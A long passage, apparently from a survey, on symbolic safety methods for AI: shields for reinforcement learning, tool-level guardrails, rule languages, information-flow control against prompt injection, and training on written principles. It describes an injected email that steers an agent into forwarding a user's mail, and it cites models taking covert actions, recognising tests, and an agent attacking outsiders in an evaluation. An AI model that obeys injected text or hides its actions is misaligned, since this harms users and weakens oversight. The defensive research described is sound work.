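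Cyc did find some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies and show the reasoning behind each selection. But few researchers outside the company took up its approach. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests this may be because Cyc was a closed system. If so, its poor reception is weaker evidence against hand-written knowledge than it seems. Restricted access can't explain why Cyc didn't learn by reading, though, since its own team had full access.

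### The capability objection

Cyc's history supports the general objection that symbolic safety sacrifices too much capability. People can prove things about a system's decisions only if they have written its rules or at least understood them, and such rules cover only a small part of what people want AI to do. Developers and customers will therefore choose learned systems that can do more, so the provably safe system will protect hardly anyone.

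The best-known support for the middle step is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton finds the same pattern throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a method that makes better use of computing power overtakes it. In 1997 a chess program defeated the world champion by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while the contents of minds are too complex to build in.

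In his essay, Sutton names search and learning as two methods that keep improving with more computation. The patrol robot's route planner is itself a search program, with explicit states and rules about legal moves, so the essay is a better argument against hand-written knowledge than against explicit structure. It is also a weaker argument against prohibitions, because a rule that keeps robots out of occupied cells is meant to record what people want, not to make the robot cleverer. The robot still needs to recognise an occupied cell, though, and learning does that far better than hand-written rules.

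Sutton goes further, saying in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (November 2025) that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element is probably a mistake. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he also thinks language models represent only roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he wants agents that learn continuously from their own experience. A proof made before deployment would be even harder to maintain for such an agent.

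### Replies to the objection

Marcus replies that the most successful systems already combine learning with explicit rules. Besides Claude Code, he counts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaProof, which finds mathematical proofs. Scientific American adds the chess program Stockfish, which pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of moves. These examples show that explicit structure needn't reduce capability. They aren't evidence for hand-written knowledge on Cyc's scale, because a proof checker or the rules of chess can be complete without common sense about everyday objects. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus writes that he doesn't expect anyone to replace language models with Cyc, but he insists that somebody still has to achieve what Lenat attempted.

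Belle and Marcus argue that hybrids are likely to be necessary for trustworthy AI, though not sufficient. Part of their case rests on studies from 2022 to 2025 in which language models reasoned and planned unreliably. Current models are far better at both, so that part of the argument is now weaker. They also point out that a network can assign some probability to an outcome that violates a constraint, which is still true.

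d’Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, concedes that the expert systems of the 1980s were inefficient compared with deep learning. He would have people extract rules from a partly trained network, reason about them and feed the results back into training. For example, a network might learn from pictures which of two towers is taller. If someone can extract the rule that when X is greater than Y, and Y is greater than Z, X is greater than Z, it will apply to towers of any height and to numbers as well.

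This would answer Sutton, since learning would supply the knowledge. But d'Avila Garcez calls extraction the main bottleneck and thinks it may be impossible for networks as large as language models. Extracted rules also only approximate the network. If they agree with it on 99% of inputs, a safety proof about the rules doesn't cover what the network does on the other 1%. He also says that the attempt to reach general intelligence by scaling alone has failed, a claim that looks premature after another year of rapid progress in learned models.

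Other replies appeal to efficiency. Jiayuan Mao, who builds neurosymbolic systems for robots, told Scientific American that a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to answer questions about objects in pictures with 99% accuracy. If a symbolic program does the reasoning, 10% of the examples are enough for the same accuracy, and 1% still gives 92%. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested a program with no neural network on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with a neural solver, it reached 31.53% on a contest leaderboard. The program works by evolutionary search, which fits Sutton's lesson better than Cyc does. Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

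In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) gives a more general reason to develop alternatives. He notes that steam power transformed industry and transport for two centuries but was the wrong technology for aircraft. Neural networks and reinforcement learning may also reach their limits, and because new technologies take decades to mature, he argues that people should be working on successors now. His argument supports funding other approaches, but it doesn't show that hand-written rules are the right one.

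The objection is weakest for jobs that need little common sense, such as keeping aircraft apart, where customers may value a proof of safety more than versatility. Another roboticist, Leslie Kaelbling, told Scientific American that she will use anything that makes her robots better, including symbols, but that Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics was almost surely a bad idea.

### Why safety researchers give these systems little attention

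The online discussion *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?* began with a question about programs that assemble neural networks from readable parts. One participant answered that nobody can change the direction of the field, and said that 77% of venture funding was going to existing AI approaches, and 26% to OpenAI alone.

Another participant doubted that money was the obstacle, since a design with strong safety guarantees and the potential for general intelligence would attract funding and staff. This participant thought the obstacle was that nobody knows of a neurosymbolic architecture that is meaningfully safer than deep learning. They also called the lack of research a big mistake and thought the work looked too daunting. The first participant agreed that such a company could find funding, but doubted it could overtake the big laboratories. Its best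 chance might be to show quickly that the method works and is safer, and then get the leading developers to adopt it, perhaps by selling itself to one of them.

These are forum comments, not a survey of the field, but they raise the right question. For a narrow agent such as the cruise control, proofs already provide assurance that tests can't match. Nobody has shown a comparable advantage for a general-purpose agent, which would need learned perception and either learned knowledge or a rule base far larger than anyone has verified.

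### Can people read a large rule base?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that symbolic systems, which advocates often describe as transparent, owe much of that impression to their labels. In a model where rain or a sprinkler makes the pavement wet, replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings does not change the program's behaviour. Wentworth adds that checking whether a node labelled "tree" responds to trees is no easier than checking what a neuron responds to.

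If engineers trained the detector mostly on standing adults, the symbol "person" may in practice mean "standing adult" in any safety rule that uses it. An auditor who reads only the rule will not discover this.

One commenter replied that the number of parts also matters. A model with five unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than one with 5,000, but people can't understand a model with either a trillion or a quadrillion. The commenter suggested the more modest conclusion that logical systems can also be giant inscrutable messes.

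Cyc is too large for one person to check by reading it. Reading 30 million assertions at ten seconds each would take about 42 years of full-time work. The reader would still not know what follows from them, because a single step of reasoning could generate tens of billions of new conclusions. Many rules also hold only in certain contexts, and Cyc has about 10,000 named contexts.

Cyc keeps a complete record of each argument, including the source of every fact and rule. To see why Cyc gave an answer, an auditor can read every step that led to it, even if there are a hundred. A language model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to its choices. However, Cyc's record of one answer gives little assurance about the next, which may depend on different rules.

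People can misread small programs too. The smart home's rules fit on a page and still surprised its developers. Marcus praises the symbolic kernel of Claude Code but also calls its 3,167 lines of code a mess.

Symbolic systems are therefore easier to inspect than neural networks, but they are not transparent by default. Engineers can read every rule in a program as small as the patrol robot's and run a model checker over the whole set. With millions of rules, they have to rely on tools and samples, as they do with neural networks. Explicit rules are still easier to search. An auditor needs only seconds to find every rule that mentions fire doors, but the search won't show which rules are missing.

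## Symbolic checks placed around a learned system

A program that tests each proposed action, such as Schneider's monitor or GRACE's guard, can be placed around a neural network that nobody fully understands. But an action that is harmless in itself can make harm unavoidable a few steps later, so some of these programs also compute where an action could lead.

### Braking before the wall

Suppose the patrol robot can raise or lower its speed by one at each step, or keep it the same, and then moves forward a number of cells equal to its new speed. It is travelling at speed 2 with 5 free cells between it and a wall, and its learned policy proposes accelerating to 3. A check that looks one step ahead allows this, because the robot moves 3 cells and has 2 left. But a robot at speed 3 needs 3 more cells to stop, 2 in the next step and 1 in the step after, so it will hit the wall even if it starts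 braking immediately.

A shield blocks the acceleration. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give a method for computing one:

1. **Specification.** Engineers write down the safety property, such as "the robot never hits a wall", in a form that lets a program recognise a violation.
2. **Abstract model.** They describe how the relevant part of the world can respond to each action. For the robot, this needs only the speed v and the number of free cells d.
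3. **Safe states.** A program starts with every state in which no violation has happened. It removes each state where every available action could lead to a violation or to a state it has already removed, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.
4. **Removal of actions.** While the robot runs, the shield looks up the current state and removes every action that could lead out of the safe set.

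In the example, the first pass removes the state with speed 2 and no free cells, because the robot hits the wall even if it slows to 1. The second pass removes speed 3 with 2 free cells. Braking from there leads to the state that the first pass removed, and any other choice hits the wall at once. The states that survive are those with

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2,

which is the distance the robot needs to brake. At speed 2 with 5 free cells, the shield therefore removes acceleration but lets the policy choose between keeping its speed and slowing down. With 6 free cells it would allow all three.

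If the world's response is uncertain, the program always assumes the worst possible one. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank whose level must stay below 100. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because a valve opened at 94 could bring the level to 100 before it is allowed to close. The model leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The agent learns this within the shield's limits.

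Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the specification can fail only if the world first does something that the model rules out, such as letting in 3 litres a second. They also prove that the shield removes an action only if some world that fits the model would make that action dangerous. Because each safe state has at least one action that keeps the system in the safe set, the agent always has a permitted action.

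The proof holds for any policy, including a half-trained one still trying out bad actions. No learned value can outweigh the removal of an action, as with Soar's "prohibit" marks. However, the shield has to stay on after training. In one version of the method, when the agent proposes a dangerous action, the shield substitutes a safe one and the agent receives the reward for the safe one, so training does not teach it to stop proposing the dangerous action.

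### When some risk is unavoidable

If the robot's brakes fail to slow it in one step out of a thousand, a shield that removes every possible violation would keep the robot still. Engineers therefore have to accept a small probability of failure and design the shield to keep the total probability below a limit.

A common shield design blocks an action only if it raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a set factor. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that this rule doesn't limit the total risk. In one example, an agent faces an unavoidable final risk of 10% and can first take two optional actions that each carry their own 10% risk. Either action alone raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, so a shield that tolerates a doubling allows each of them when it comes up. An agent that takes both has a total risk of 1 −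 0.9³ = 27.1%.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can guarantee a limit on the chance of disaster without sometimes interfering with an agent that already respects it. For example, a coin toss might send an agent to room A or room B, each of which offers a safe action and a reckless one that always ends in disaster. If the limit is a 50% chance of disaster, an agent that would be reckless in only one room respects it, but an agent that would be reckless in both does not. When an agent is about to be reckless in A, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in B.

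A shield can keep risk within the limit by assuming the worst about the room it didn't see, but in experiments by Heck and colleagues, such a shield allowed no more than one that forbids all avoidable risk. They got better results by recording what the agent tried to do and, between runs, adding the choices that the shield could allow without exceeding the limit. The guarantee holds throughout, but updating the shield during a run would break it. A permissive shield may also need a very long record.

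These methods need the probabilities in advance, as does *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which guarantees safety throughout training. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from samples instead. If the brakes fail in 2 out of 100 simulated attempts, the best estimate is 2%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. The shield assumes the worst value in each interval. The guarantee therefore has a confidence level as well as a limit, for example 95% confidence that the probability of a violation is below the limit.

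In tests on small simulated tasks, including a version of Pac-Man, shields that used only the best estimates often missed the required level of safety when data was limited. The cautious shields met it, but the agent received somewhat less reward, and with very few samples the method could not produce a shield. The method also needs a simulator that can try every action in every state of a finite model. It needs either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for each one, because an event that never appears in the samples may still be possible.

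Other recent work further reduces the need for a model. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recompute the shield as the agent explores, which raises the problem of how much risk to accept while the estimates are still poor. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train a network to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer than checking single steps did, without reducing performance. *ProSh* (2025) also relies on a learned estimate of risk, and its formal guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. Engineers who use such a shield still have to test a neural network, though one with a narrower task.

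The model can be easy to build when the environment is a program, unlike a real warehouse, which has no source code to generate a model from. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model for a grid world with one command.

### Checks on a language model's tools

A language-model agent that handles airline bookings acts through tools, ordinary programs that can check a request before carrying it out. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call these checks symbolic guardrails in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* and examine how much of an agent's safety they can cover.

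A review of 80 benchmarks for testing the safety and security of tool-using agents found no requirement precise enough to verify in 85% of them. Most of these, 61% of the total, state no requirement at all and rely on the agent's common sense. The other 24% give only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Common sense was an unreliable standard. In one benchmark, the agent is supposed to refuse on privacy grounds to say whether a sales lead is qualified, but to answer a nearly identical question in another task.

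Hong and colleagues then studied three agents with narrow jobs: an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. After they set aside statements that were not requirements on the agent, 126 remained. Code could enforce 93 of these (74%): 42 of 51 for the airline agent, 17 of 18 for the car assistant and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant.

Nearly all of the 93 requirements needed only simple checks. For instance, the tool can test whether a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. Other checks reject output in the wrong format, ask the user for confirmation through a fixed dialogue, or show a prepared message instead of one the model writes. Only five, all for the medical assistant, needed rules about the order of actions or the movement of data.

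The requirements that code could not enforce were mostly of four kinds:

- **Style.** The medical assistant should stay neutral in how it talks to people.
- **No invented information.** The airline agent should say nothing that didn't come from the user or the tools.
- **Procedure.** The airline agent should ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- **Common sense.** The airline agent should offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to judge what counts as asking.

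Engineers can sometimes rewrite such a requirement so that code can enforce it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer replies with the exact word "compensation". That rule is easy to enforce, but it would keep the tool blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

Next, they ran the agents with and without the checks. In both cases the agent's instructions contained all the rules.

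| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, two general tools | 39% | 64% | not tested |
| Medical records, GPT-5, eight specific tools | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, hostile user, two general tools | 78% | not measured | not tested |
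| Medical records, hostile user, eight specific tools | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the checks, no run broke an enforceable rule. Hong and colleagues didn't measure this, but it follows from the design, because the tools reject every request that fails a check and the same checks define what counts as a violation.

More surprisingly, task success rose in every comparison, although the increases for the airline agent are small enough to be chance. After looking through the records, Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks help because they return an error message explaining the problem, so the agent can try something else. Without a check, an agent that makes a forbidden change often stops there with the wrong result.

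The study covers only three agents. A language model wrote the medical requirements, and language models played the users. The researchers implemented 23 of the 34 enforceable medical requirements, because most of the rest needed expert knowledge, such as the correct dosage units for each drug. They counted a run as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply the information a check needed, which may overstate the number of real violations. GPT-5 broke far fewer airline rules than GPT-4o, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably break fewer still. But even a low rate leads to many violations over enough bookings, and a few lines of code can prevent every violation of these rules.

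### Rule languages

Hong and colleagues put their checks inside the tools. A rule language instead lets engineers keep the rules in one place and apply them to different agents. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) developed one such language, *AgentSpec*, in which a rule names a trigger, a condition to check and a response. One rule has the trigger "transfer money", the condition "the recipient is not a family member" and the response "ask the user". The program that runs the agent evaluates the rule just before the transfer, and the check adds only milliseconds.

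Wang and colleagues tested such rules on three types of agent. For agents that write and run code, the rules caught over 90% of the unsafe programs. They also stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out any of the hazardous tasks. Without them, the robot had followed 79% of the dangerous instructions in one category, which involved breaking things. Its success rate on harmless tasks fell from 59% to 54%. With the rules in place, a self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously committed violations.

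However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the results show that the language can express such rules but not that people will think of the right ones. When they had OpenAI's o1 write the rules from a few examples, the rules for the household robot caught only 71% of the hazards, and those for the car worked in five of the eight scenarios.

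Like a "prohibit" mark in Soar, a rule covers only the action it names. For example, one rule stops the robot from pouring water onto anything that isn't on a list of objects that may get wet. Only the action "pour" triggers this rule, so it doesn't apply if the robot drops a full mug onto a laptop.

### Tracking where information came from

Some attacks use only actions the agent normally takes. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails and send the summary to a manager, but one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to an outside address. A rule against sending email would prevent the agent from doing its job. The problem is that a stranger's text influenced the decision to send, which security researchers call prompt injection.

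Information-flow control attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and the other records who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several pieces of data carries the restrictions of all of them. A mixture of trusted and untrusted text is therefore untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document, and Bob, Cy and Di may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a summary of both. Nobody can tell which parts of its input a language model used, so the model's output gets the combined labels of all that input.

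*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that checks these labels before each tool call. FIDES allows a consequential action only if untrusted text did not influence the decision to take it. It allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Engineers can require either condition or both for a given tool.

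On its own, this would stop the agent from acting as soon as it read an outside email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text under a name, such as "email 1", and shows the main model only the name. The model can still have a tool send "email 1" to the manager. If it needs a summary, it passes the name to a second language model that has no tools, and FIDES stores the summary in the same way. If the next step depends on the email's content, the main model can request an answer from a fixed set, such as yes or no to whether the email requests a meeting. A malicious email can influence that answer but can't add instructions to it.

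CaMeL, another design from 2025, uses the same separation more strictly. Its main model makes the whole plan without seeing any tool results, so an attacker's text can't change it. FIDES lets the model read stored text if it has to, but labels everything the model does afterwards as untrusted.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Of the planted attacks, 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, and none succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. As with the airline rules, the setup largely guaranteed this result, because the researchers had labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attackers use. In a real office, somebody has to decide which sources to trust without a list of the attacks.

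In tests without attacks, FIDES lowered the agent's success rate from 75% to 59% on office tasks and from 98.8% to 52.5% on banking tasks. Many of the failures were intentional, because some tasks ask the agent to read a bill and pay it, and honest and fraudulent bills have the same label. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, made better use of the stored names and completed 68% of the travel tasks under FIDES, compared with 41% for GPT-4o.

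In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report a smaller loss with FIDES and CaMeL, of up to 30%, and argue that the usual comparison is unfair. Commercial agents already ask a person to approve most consequential actions, but the usual tests assume that someone approves everything the unprotected agent does and that nobody is available to approve the protected agent's actions. Kolluri and colleagues count approvals instead, since an agent with labels needs to ask only about actions that break a rule.

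They also built Prudentia, an agent whose model receives the rules and can take them into account when planning. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, Prudentia can ask the user once to vouch for the email, while an agent without this option would need approval for each job. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals. When Prudentia asks the user to vouch for an email, the protection depends on the user's judgement, because vouching for a malicious email would let its instructions through.

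Even with correct labels, the guarantee doesn't cover every failure. A malicious email can make the second model write a false or empty summary. Someone who can observe which tools the agent uses may also learn something secret. For example, if the agent contacts a lawyer only when a confidential email mentions a lawsuit, an observer who sees the contact can infer that the email mentioned one. FIDES also treats the main model and the user's request as trusted, so the labels don't protect against a main model that makes mistakes or pursues its own aims.

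### Three conditions for a guarantee

A check outside the network can guarantee that an agent never takes a forbidden action if every action passes through the check, the check's result does not depend on a learned model's judgement, and the information it uses is true.

A design can easily miss one of these, as the airline agent's does. In the version with checks, the cancellation tool compares the ticket's owner with a customer number, but the language model supplies that number. If the model fills in the owner's number when somebody else is asking, the check passes and the wrong person cancels the ticket. A tool that takes the number from the customer's login would not have this weakness.

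AgentSpec lets engineers drop the second condition. When an action breaks a rule, one option is to have a language model reconsider it, which may help but provides no guarantee. A shield for the warehouse robot meets the condition in its own program, but it still needs a learned detector to find people, and that detector makes some errors.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a design for regulated companies, with checks before, during and after each action. In a simulated purchasing task, the agent never broke a strict rule as long as the tests were exact. When Besanson introduced errors into the tests and the machinery around them, the number of violations depended on those errors rather than on how many chances the agent had to break a rule. This is the main attraction of such a design, because engineers can test and repair a small program much more easily than a large network. Besanson also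 warns that the system is not safe if the rules omit some kind of harm.

### Agents that can do almost anything

All three conditions are harder to meet for a general-purpose agent, such as a coding assistant that can run any command and open any website. Of the 80 benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 55 test such agents, and none of those 55 includes a verifiable rule that applies across tasks.

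Checking actions is difficult partly because a single permitted action can contain thousands of others. An airline agent's request for a cancellation names the action, so a tool can test it. A coding agent, however, may ask to run a program that could delete files, send data or start further programs. AgentSpec can search the program's text for a delete command, but a program can assemble the command from pieces while it runs. No checker can predict for every possible program whether it will delete something.

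Engineers can get around this by moving the check to the operating system, which carries out every deletion, whichever program requests it. If the agent's account has no permission to change the backups, and the operating system has no flaw the agent can exploit, nothing the agent writes can change them. Similarly, a network filter that let Mythos 5 reach only the machines in AISI's test would have blocked its attacks on outsiders, regardless of its reasoning about the target, but would also have removed the open internet access that the test included.

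However, the operating system has little information about what an action means. It can detect that a program is sending a message to a certain address, but not that the message is fraudulent or that a piece of code contains a deliberate flaw. Much of the harm a general-purpose agent could do is of this kind. It would use the same tools as honest work and may consist only of words. Nobody can list all such acts beforehand, and a rule that mentions "harm" directly needs, in practice, a person or another language model to judge what counts as harm.

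A company can reduce the problem by giving the agent narrower tools. Before Hong and colleagues added any checks, their medical assistant broke far fewer rules with eight specific tools than with two general ones, and with the checks it completed about as many tasks. Narrow tools suit a company that needs an agent for one job, but they make an assistant much less useful to someone who wants it to do whatever comes up.

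Guarantees for such an assistant therefore cover particular acts that engineers can specify and a program can recognise. The assistant can't make a payment above $50 without approval, change the backups, or send a file labelled confidential to an outside address. Whether it gives sound medical advice or tells the truth about its work still depends on how its developers trained it.

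## Mixing rules and learning inside one system

Shields and guardrails check a learned system's outputs without changing the system itself. Engineers can also combine rules and learning more closely by training a network on written principles, having a learning system supply a symbolic agent's rules, or accepting an AI system's output only with a proof that it is safe. The possible safety guarantees then depend mostly on whether the network, the rules or a proof checker determines the final decision.

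### Written principles in training

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a short list of written principles instead of human judgements of harm. A model answered harmful prompts, criticised each answer against a principle drawn at random from the list, and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers against the principles, and the researchers fitted a reward model to its choices. To change a principle, developers can edit a sentence and retrain, without paying people to compare thousands of answers again.

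Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches a model the text of its rules. The model first answers prompts with the relevant safety policy in its context and writes reasoning that refers to the policy. A second model grades the results, and the developers keep the best ones. They then delete the policy from the prompts and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.

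Schoen and colleagues tried this with rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. The trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the fall.

Developers can also write the principles as broad values, such as honesty or care, instead of detailed rules. Broad values help with exceptions that nobody listed, but they make compliance harder to check. A program can test whether an answer contains a phone number, but a person or another model has to judge whether it shows care.

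The principles affect the model only through its parameters, however they are worded. As in training from human feedback, the model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, and training makes bad answers rarer but does not eliminate them. Once the model is in use, these methods do not check its answers against the principles before the user receives them. A model whose reasoning includes the right rule is easier to audit, but the network still produces its next action.

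### Logic in the training score

Engineers can write a rule as a formula and penalise the network in training when its outputs are likely to break it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) give a standard version in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*. Training minimises

task error + w · (−log P(the rule holds)),

where w sets the weight of the rule and the network's own output probabilities determine P.

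Suppose the patrol robot's network outputs a probability p that the next cell contains a person and a probability q of entering that cell. The rule forbids entering an occupied cell, so if the two outputs are independent, it holds with probability 1 − pq. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, that probability is 0.55, and the penalty before weighting is 0.60. If training cuts q to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.09. But cutting p to 0.1 while q stays at 0.5 lowers the penalty further, to 0.05. The network can therefore reduce the penalty by failing to report the person.

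A neural network can learn to satisfy a system's rules while confusing the concepts those rules refer to. Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023) call this a reasoning shortcut in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. In one of their examples, a car learns to stop for pedestrians and red lights but confuses the two. This does no harm while both mean "stop". If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, with a rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive into pedestrians. Accurate labels for people in the training data make such shortcuts less likely, but many training sets lack these labels.

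d’Avila Garcez favours building logic into a network's training or structure, and accepts that data can revise the rules. That is useful for a rule about how the world works, which may be false. It is the wrong arrangement for a prohibition. If most drivers in the training data speed, the data contradict the speed limit, and learning would weaken the rule that the engineers added to prevent speeding.

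### Output layers with built-in constraints

A network can obey a formula in every case if engineers build the formula into its last layer. In the simplest design, the network gives each action a a score z(a), and the layer computes

π(a) = e^z(a) / (sum of e^z(b) over the permitted actions b)

for permitted actions and sets π(a) = 0 for the rest. A forbidden action then has probability exactly zero whatever the parameters are, so further training can't bring it back.

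OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) compares training alone with training plus enforced rules. Developers often need a model's output in an exact format so that another program can read it. Training alone brought a version of GPT-4o to 93% on OpenAI's test of complicated formats. OpenAI then added a program that, before the model generates each piece of text, blocks any continuation that could not lead to a valid result, and the score rose to 100%.

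The constraint covers only the form of the output. For example, a format can limit a payment to $50, but the model may still enter $40 for a $30 bill.

The same limit applies to layers that enforce logical formulas. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) lists 243 requirements for the labels a self-driving car's vision system gives to a scene, such as that a traffic light can't be both red and green. The labels from leading networks often violated these requirements. A final step that changes the labels just enough to satisfy every requirement guarantees that they are consistent, but they can still be wrong. If the light is red and the network labels it both red and green, the correction may remove "red".

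A layer that enforces "if there is a person, do not enter" could satisfy the rule by changing the network's detection from "person" to "no person". Engineers can prevent this by letting the layer change only the action. The rule is then a hard constraint inside the network, but it still depends on the network detecting people correctly.

### Language models that write Soar rules

When a language model writes the rules for a symbolic agent, the agent's decision procedure still selects every action. This leaves open who checks the rules before they run.

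*NL2GenSym* tests this approach on water-jug puzzles, such as measuring exactly 1 litre with a 3-litre and a 5-litre jug. One language model reads the puzzle, reference material on Soar and an example, then writes a set of rules, which Soar runs immediately. A second language model, the critic, receives the record of the run and suggests improvements, and the cycle repeats. The best rules so far become examples for the next round.

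The researchers used 100 puzzles, some of them with three jugs. They counted a set of rules as a failure if it did not solve its puzzle within 500,000 decision cycles.

| Source of the rules | Puzzles solved | Average decision cycles when solved |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown one example | 55% | 20,344 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, full method | 86% | 14 |
| Qwen Max, shown one example | 66% | 20,670 |
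| Qwen Max, full method | 91% | 16 |

The shortest possible solutions average about 8 cycles. The gap in speed is so large partly because the human rules were deliberately basic and searched almost blindly. The language models found better strategies, such as never returning to a combination of water levels that the agent had already tried. Running the rules and criticising the results helped considerably, as the success rate fell by 23 percentage points without the critic. Neither model produced a working set of rules without an example.

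A trial run and another language model therefore do check the rules. The trial run tests whether the rules reach the goal and how fast. It doesn't test for forbidden actions, since no action in a water-jug puzzle could hurt anyone. If engineers used the same method for the patrol robot and ranked rules by the number of moves, rules that send the robot through occupied cells would often rank first, and the method would then use them as examples for the next round.

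One remedy is to have people write the prohibitions and let the language model write only the rules that propose and compare operators. Soar would then discard a prohibited operator whatever preferences the generated rules gave it. As with chunking, the new rules could still bypass a prohibition indirectly, so the engineers would need to check each generated set with a model checker such as nuXmv before loading it onto the robot.

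### Norms learned from conversation

SocialBot, a dialogue agent that runs on a symbolic cognitive architecture called Companion, learns norms from the people those norms protect. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives the example of Karli, who says, "Do not share my medical records." After getting married, she adds that the agent may tell her husband which prescriptions she takes. The agent then has to work out what she now permits.

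SocialBot turns each such sentence into a record with a context, a kind of behaviour and a verdict. Before it shares something about a person, it has to derive from that person's own statements that sharing is permissible. If it can't, it replies, "Sorry I can't say." When a permission and a prohibition both cover an act, it decides between them as follows:

- If the prohibition covers everything that the permission covers, the later statement prevails.
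- Otherwise the prohibition prevails, whichever came first.

The ban on sharing medical records covers everything in the later permission about prescriptions, so the agent may tell Karli's husband about them. If she had first allowed the agent to share all her records and then told it not to mention prescriptions to her husband, it would keep only the prescriptions from him.

These rules protect privacy, sometimes more than the speaker intends. Suppose Karli forbids the agent from telling her husband about her prescriptions and a year later says, "You may share my medical records with anyone." The old prohibition is narrower than the new permission, so it still applies. To lift it, she has to mention both her husband and the prescriptions.

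Olson and colleagues proved that the rules never classify the same act as both permissible and impermissible in the same context. They then tested SocialBot on 1,536 constructed dialogues about tastes in things such as food and drink. The dialogues covered every combination of statements in the study's design, and SocialBot answered all of them correctly. This is good evidence that SocialBot implements the rules, but the dialogues used simple sentences and only one kind of action. It also considers only one person's norms at a time, so it can't weigh Karli's wishes against her husband's.

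The person with the most at stake supplies the norm here, and a theorem covers how the agent combines norms. There is no such guarantee for how the agent translates a sentence into logic. If SocialBot misses a permission, it stays silent and Karli can repeat herself, but if it misses a prohibition after she has given a general permission, it discloses what she wanted to keep private. The agent could reduce this risk by telling her in plain words what it has understood and asking her to confirm.

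### Guaranteed Safe AI

A proof checker can also make the final decision. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs in which any kind of AI system must come with a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, each of which can be weak or strong.

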